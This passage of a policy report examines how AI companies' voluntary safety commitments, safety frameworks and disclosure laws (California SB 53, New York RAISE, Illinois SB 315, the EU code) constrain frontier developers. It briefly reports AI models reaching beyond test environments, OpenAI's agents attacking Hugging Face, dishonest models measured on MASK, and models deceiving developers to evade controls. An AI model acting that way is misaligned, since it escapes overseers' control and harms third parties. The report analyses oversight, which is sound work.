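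A high score also doesn't prove good conduct. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they earned their points for marking such content without doing anything. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. The scores therefore measure how well companies documented their conduct, and nearly all of the documents are the companies' own statements about what they did.

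Few of the 30 indicators concern who holds power inside a company. The closest is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. To pass, a company had to identify this team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of preparing to launch a model. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not pass. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

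The commitments' wording made the scoring harder. For instance, signatories promised to work on "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or keeping young children from using it unsupervised. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that never built one arguably had no obligations. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

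Vague wording also let companies judge their own compliance generously. Salesforce counted its rewards for finding security flaws towards the commitment on outside reporting, although it had not specified that these rewards covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already credited that material as public reporting. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend fitting commitments to each company's business, since protecting model weights is barely relevant to a company that hardly develops models. Companies could then report publicly, six months after signing, on what they had done about each commitment.

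It is much harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. About 3 percentage points of that gap come from the scoring method, because belonging to the forum was largely enough to earn one of the 30 available points. Most of the rest is probably because the members are bigger and have larger safety teams. Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with companies that had not signed, or with the signatories' own conduct before July 2023, though either comparison would have helped.

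A repeated survey could at least show whether companies become more open over time. Wang and colleagues took their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored developers since 2023 on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself and its use. Developers may reveal little even when researchers ask them directly. When asked for the December 2025 edition how it acquires training data, OpenAI listed publicly available information, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The answer scored zero, which is reasonable because almost any large developer could have written it. One answer can't establish the overall trend, but it shows why a count of published documents would overstate openness.

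### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they centre on a document and anyone can see whether a company has published it. According to Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, the major US developers promised world leaders in Seoul to maintain safety frameworks and follow them.

Companies have a fairly good record of publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and other leading companies followed with their own, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. By 2025 a dozen companies had published one. The summit may well have helped the practice spread, but a few developers had already started it.

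Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August 2025, six months after a deadline it had set for itself.

The August version of xAI's framework had an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, because coding agents act with less supervision than models that only answer questions. xAI's reply would be more persuasive if the framework had made an exception for coding models before the release. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, apparently also for dishonesty,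 just under the limit.

Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

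In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for any model in that class. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two commentators on AI safety, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

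Each of the three companies argued that its rule did not cover the case, and none admitted to breaking a rule. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether the rule applied. Gallagher, a critic, selected these cases and did not count the releases in which companies followed their frameworks without dispute, so the account cannot show how often frameworks fail. But it shows that a company can publish a precise threshold and still decide for itself, after seeing the results, which models the threshold applies to.

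### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Gallagher judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to be the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Under the policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a specified dangerous capability, it would put specified safeguards in place or pause.

Some evidence suggests that the policy affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic might have added the protections without a policy, but staff at least had one that specified in advance which finding should lead to them.

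The same release brought a complaint that Anthropic had already weakened its promises. In 2023 the company had committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but replied that the original promise had also included detailed evaluations to give early warning of those capabilities, and that the current policy lacked these evaluations. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not flag the removal of the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

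Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding that a model had them could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

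The two explanations call for different remedies. Karnofsky describes a conflict of interest, in which the people who measure a model's capabilities work for the company that an unwelcome result would hurt. Much of that conflict would go away if an outside evaluator made the final decision on the measurement. Kaplan's complaint would remain, because a correct measurement would still require Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. A safety argument also supports his complaint. If the most careful developer pauses alone, less careful developers may take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

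In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns. Gallagher replies to Kaplan that the policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. On this view, the remedy is rules that bind every developer. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had meanwhile written a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53.

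Kaplan and his critics largely agree about the cause but disagree about what a company should do until such rules exist. Companies do need to revise their policies, since a threshold chosen in 2023 could easily turn out to be badly placed. But Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons, as Gallagher reports them, both concern the disadvantages of keeping the old requirements, not a discovery by Anthropic that they were mistaken. A promise to pause matters only when pausing has serious disadvantages, so a company that withdraws its promise because of them gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next one. A developer could instead promise to pause only if its main rivals did the same, which would meet Kaplan's objection, but someone would have to verify what the rivals were doing.

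### The White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, places several rivals under the same promises. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino notes that three of them had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. President Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

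The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control. The innermost layer is the internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems. Moving outward, the other layers are the internal audit team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and the independent board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problems they report.

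The 2023 commitments mostly listed things a company should do, such as red-teaming its models or marking generated images, and created no means of monitoring whether it did them. The accord focuses less on particular safeguards and more on who should check them, which partly addresses Wang and colleagues' criticism of the earlier commitments. It also extends to the board, which the 2023 commitments did not cover.

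The accord still leaves most of the difficult choices to the companies. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It does not say what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Companies do not have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

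The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could ease the problem that Kaplan described, because companies that adopt a precaution together do not fall behind one another. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development. A law could impose the same precaution on every developer without an agreement between competitors. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

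### What signatories have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators, but only partly because of the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised earlier in September to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. On 18 September, 11 days before the signing, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

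On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both Amodei's promise and the accord. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks over the previous year, so their relationship predates both the promise and the accord.

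Anthropic has given the outside evaluator METR fairly generous terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Earlier in the talks, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

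OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the week California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the accord.

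OpenAI's pilot programme may satisfy the accord but still fall short of what the company had promised before. After Amodei's pledge in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

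Apollo's work inside OpenAI is limited to a team of six for four months, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

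Peer pressure from Anthropic's promise led Altman to make a matching pledge for OpenAI, its closest rival, within days, faster than any law could have worked. But the pressure had limits, because OpenAI had then made two promises of different strength and could choose to report its progress against the weaker one.

The companies have since agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. White House officials met all the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX in xAI's place, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put their internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that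 date to review the company's compliance.

The 2023 commitments lacked these deadlines. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has met some of them, provided it names its auditor and the members of its committee. But each company's standards are internal, so a company could meet every deadline with standards that nobody outside has read.

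## What disclosure laws require of AI companies

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each turned some of AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. New York and Illinois adopted most of the wording of California's law, SB 53, so a reader who understands SB 53 will understand much of the other two. The EU rules require more detail, which companies send mainly to a regulator.

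### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53 covers developers whose models pass 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, the law applies as soon as a company starts training a model that it intends to take past that point, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

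The $500 million threshold for being a large frontier developer is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary. Money raised from investors does not count, so a start-up with several billion dollars in funding and almost no sales could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

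Large developers must publish a framework covering ten topics: recognised standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from those thresholds, release reviews, third-party assessment, model weights, incidents, risks from using models inside the company, updates to the framework, and internal governance. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. Read literally, this wording would let a developer that rarely uses outside evaluators cover third-party assessment by saying so.

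The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have helped address the complaint that Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 without flagging it in its main list of changes, provided the change was material. But the 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. It is unclear from the text which version binds the company in the meantime.

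Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains mostly what a customer would learn anyway: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

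The report is due when the company deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving the model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, or test it as OpenAI was testing its agents in July 2026, without publishing anything about it.

Large developers instead cover internal use in the risk summaries they send, usually every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses that risk. The company has to describe this in its framework, which it writes itself. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read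 them.

Frontier developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. The only other case is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

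Much of what worries safety researchers falls outside this definition. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, since nothing suggests that the attack killed or injured anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage. A company could also lose control of its agents dozens of times in testing without having to report it.

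The public sees even less, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Redactions do not need official approval, and officials do not routinely see the removed material.

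SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A developer below the revenue threshold that lied about its model's dangers would break SB 53 but face no fine under it, although California could still use its general consumer law. For large developers, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

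### Where New York and Illinois differ

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have used it as one. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. They share the same two thresholds, ten topics, grounds for redaction and ban on false statements.

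New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally harsher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

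The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still goes further than California's law in several places. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten topics, which should make it harder to comply with only a statement of general attitude. The attorney general and the courts will have to decide how much detail is enough. A developer also needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

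New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. The clock starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so it cannot delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside that definition.

New York also gives responsibility for its law to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which developers fund. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. This could eventually matter more than any difference in the laws' current wording, because New York can add requirements without passing another law.

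Every large developer must file a statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. If its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. The statement must also name three people officials can contact. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

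The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the senate and 110 to 0 in the house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

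The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's wording on frameworks with New York's 72-hour deadline, fines and ownership statement. Illinois developers must renew the ownership statement every year instead of every two. The act also adds two publication duties. It requires the risk summaries that accompany a new model to be machine-readable, so that the claims in them are easier to verify. This partly addresses the complaint about inconsistent formats under California's training-data law.

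The larger addition is the published results of the yearly independent audit that Illinois requires. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must state whether the company substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe and explain any material deviations, and identify the information the auditor reviewed. This gives readers a second account to compare with the company's own. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with earlier laws, under which developers document and report their own compliance.

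Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a national standard in practice because developers operate nationwide. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three laws into federal law and bar the states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but the gaps in the state laws would carry over into federal law, and New York's office might lose its power to fill them.

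### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models on the European market. A company can show how it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter call it a voluntary tool. A company that does not sign still has to satisfy the act in some other way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

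Signatories must write a safety framework, as in California, but the code specifies the framework's contents in more detail. A company has to define risk tiers, meaning levels of danger that a model might reach, and justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It has to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. None of the state laws requires such a forecast, though it could give a regulator some warning before a dangerous model exists.

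The timing is also stricter. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a version number and a record of what changed and why.

Before releasing a model, a signatory of the EU code has to carry out a full assessment and decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. If a company's senior staff discussed a worrying test result for an afternoon and then released the model, the meeting alone could satisfy the company's framework in California. Under the EU code, the company would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable under criteria it had already justified to the AI Office.

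The company still sets those criteria itself. The main outside constraint is that the framework must be "state of the art", a standard that rises as other developers improve. This could stop a company from adopting criteria far laxer than its competitors', but it would do less if all of them were lax. The code therefore comes close to requiring a minimum standard, but it doesn't specify what the minimum is.

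Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that their framework or their adherence to it has weakened. The review must cover any cases in which the company did not follow its framework, and why. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and not lie about doing so, but it does not require them to look for their own breaches. A cautious lawyer might even advise against looking, since a company that has not investigated can more easily claim that it spoke in good faith.

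| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | Framework, report with each model, internal-use risk summaries, critical incidents | The same, plus major owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Framework, report on each model, serious incidents |
| To whom | The public (framework and model report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | The public (framework and model report); office in the Department of Financial Services (the rest) | The public (framework, model report and audit report); state emergency agency, in part also the attorney general (the rest) | The AI Office |
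| What they may redact | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, matters protected by other laws | The same | The same, including in the published audit report | Nothing in the copy of the framework for the AI Office |
| Which duties apply | Publish, be truthful, follow the framework | The same three | The same three | Disclose to the regulator, be truthful, follow the framework, and in part meet a minimum standard |
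| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Boards and the power to stop a release

Each of the three state laws makes internal governance one of the ten topics in a company's framework. California's law requires the company to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and New York's requires the same description in detail. None of the three requires a company to disclose who sits on its board or who can stop a release.

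A company could probably satisfy California's law with a sentence such as "A senior executive oversees this framework and reports regularly to leadership." Even if this were true, a reader would not learn who the executive is, whether they can block a release, whether the chief executive can overrule them, or whether the board would hear about it. The topic on release decisions adds little, because it covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards, and a review need not give anyone a veto.

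The duty to follow the framework may discourage a developer that gives someone a veto over releases from describing it in the published document. If the developer writes that its head of safety must approve every release, a release without that approval becomes a violation. The chief executive can lawfully ignore the head of safety's advice if the document only requires consultation.

SB 53 and SB 315 treat directors as recipients of information. Large developers must share employees' anonymous safety concerns, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This will make it hard for directors to claim later that they weren't told of the concerns. The public does not learn who the directors are or what they did.

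The ownership statements in New York and Illinois are slightly more informative about who holds power. They could reveal that an investor or a cloud provider holds a large stake in a private AI company, which outsiders do not always know. But ownership may not show who controls a company, because founders may hold special voting shares, and a non-profit may appoint the directors of a company in which others own most of the equity. Both states must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear from the legal texts whether the ownership details will be public.

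Illinois has the most specific requirement. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor who takes the word "empowerment" seriously has to ask whether these people can act on what they find. The assessment will be in the report the company publishes, subject to redaction. It could be the first legally required public account of whether safety staff at an AI company have any power, but none will appear before 2028.

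The EU code requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document that draws mainly on the code, illustrates this with sections on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The code also calls for a description of whether outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. This is the closest any of the texts comes to requiring disclosure of who can stop a release, but the code's list of what a framework must contain includes neither the names of directors nor the holder of a veto.

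New York and Illinois could close part of this gap fairly easily. Both laws let the responsible agency require information in the ownership statement beyond the listed items. Each agency could ask companies to name their directors and to identify which role, if any, can block a release. The companies might challenge such a request in court.

### How large the fines are

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU's maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

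The same company would face at most $1 million for a violation in California. On revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU maximum is about 11 days of revenue. If a euro is treated as a dollar, California would have to prove 600 separate violations at the full amount to match one maximum EU fine. New York and Illinois, which have higher fines for repeat violations, would have to prove 201. New York's original penalty of $10 million would have been one-sixtieth of the EU maximum.

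These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. None of the state laws defines how to count violations, so a prosecutor might treat each skipped test or misleading sentence as a separate one. The EU figure is a maximum. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. It also considers the company's commitments under the code. A cooperative signatory would presumably be fined far less than 3% for a first offence.

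An American fine would be a serious expense for a company of that size, however, only under a very generous count of violations. Suppose that skipping a required test lets a company with $20 billion in annual revenue release a model a week early. If that week is worth a thousandth of its annual revenue, the company gains $20 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if it were certain, and it would matter less if it were not. A fine might still deter the company by drawing publicity or by helping people who sue it over an actual harm. It would matter more to smaller companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer.

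The EU also penalises more kinds of evasion. Article 101 covers companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, or that refuse the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The addition of incomplete answers is useful because a true answer can still leave out important facts.

### Should companies write their own rules?

All four sets of rules largely leave companies to make the central judgement of how much risk is too much. There are good reasons for this. The EU code says that finding the most effective methods for ensuring a model's safety "remains an evolving challenge", and that more efficient methods should be recognised if a company can show they achieve equal or better safety. A statute with a fixed list of tests would give companies little reason to look for such methods.

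The approach is also politically achievable. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that companies should publish their plans, as the vote in the Illinois house suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 1047, which went further, was vetoed.

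Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which makes competition fairer. California's legislature likewise found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently. If so, the law mainly constrains developers that lag behind on these practices or would like to stop them. That constraint is useful because a company can no longer drop its framework altogether when a competitor gets ahead.

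SB 53 sets no minimum standard of care, so a court can ask whether a company followed its own plan but not whether the plan was careful enough. Brookings therefore overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The law mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature observes that safety will partly depend on it.

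Critics of self-written rules argue that these rules put the most legal risk on the developers most willing to commit themselves. Suppose one developer promises to run 20 specified tests before each release and runs 19, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs five. The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the first was much more careful.

ARI objects that SB 53 provides no systematic check, which makes the problem worse because even the developer that ran 19 tests may never be caught. Independent audits would help with this, but they wouldn't fix the vague promise, which is an example of what Shen and colleagues call a specification gap. If a company promises only "appropriate testing", an auditor has little to measure its tests against.

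A law can dictate how safe a model must be, which tests a company must run, or only which decisions it must write down precisely. Much of this argument overlooks these differences and treats prescription as all or nothing. The EU code mostly requires companies to write down their decisions. Signatories must define their own risk tiers, justify them and state what happens when a model reaches each one. This leaves room for better methods and makes it harder for companies to make vague promises. But a company can still set a lax threshold, as long as it states it precisely. Preventing that requires a standard set by someone other than the company, such as the state baseline that Newsom's administration proposed in November 2026.

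The case for flexibility is much weaker for internal governance than for testing. A legislature may be unable to specify the right test for biological risk, but it doesn't need that expertise to require a company to state which role can refuse a release and who can overrule the refusal. These answers won't become outdated as models improve, and they reveal few trade secrets. A company could still appoint a figurehead and truthfully report that he has a veto, so someone would need to check whether he has ever been able to use it.

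## Company structure and board composition

An AI company's head of safety can block a release only if the chief executive agrees or the board insists. Boards have broadly similar powers whatever a company's legal form. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can order management to hold back a model. The legal form affects which interests directors have to consider, who can replace them and who can sue them.

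### What the legal form changes

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta are ordinary corporations, whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Directors can still delay a dangerous model, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith and on reasonable information, and directors can usually argue that a disaster would cost shareholders money. That argument is weaker if the harm would fall on strangers and cost the company little. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's directors had justified by the site's community culture rather than by value for shareholders.

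Under Delaware law, directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important legal risks. After three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), because the board allegedly had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Such suits are hard to win, and they target failures to monitor risks rather than decisions to accept them. SB 53 and similar laws may make them slightly easier to win, because a board with no way of learning whether staff follow the published safety framework is now failing to monitor compliance with a statute.

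The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not rank these interests, so directors can put safety ahead of profit with little legal risk, but they can also put profit first.

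People the company harms cannot sue over how its directors struck that balance. In Delaware only shareholders can, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2% would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Shareholders who meet the threshold must still show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that nobody of sound judgment would have approved their decision.

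A company can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024, but the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

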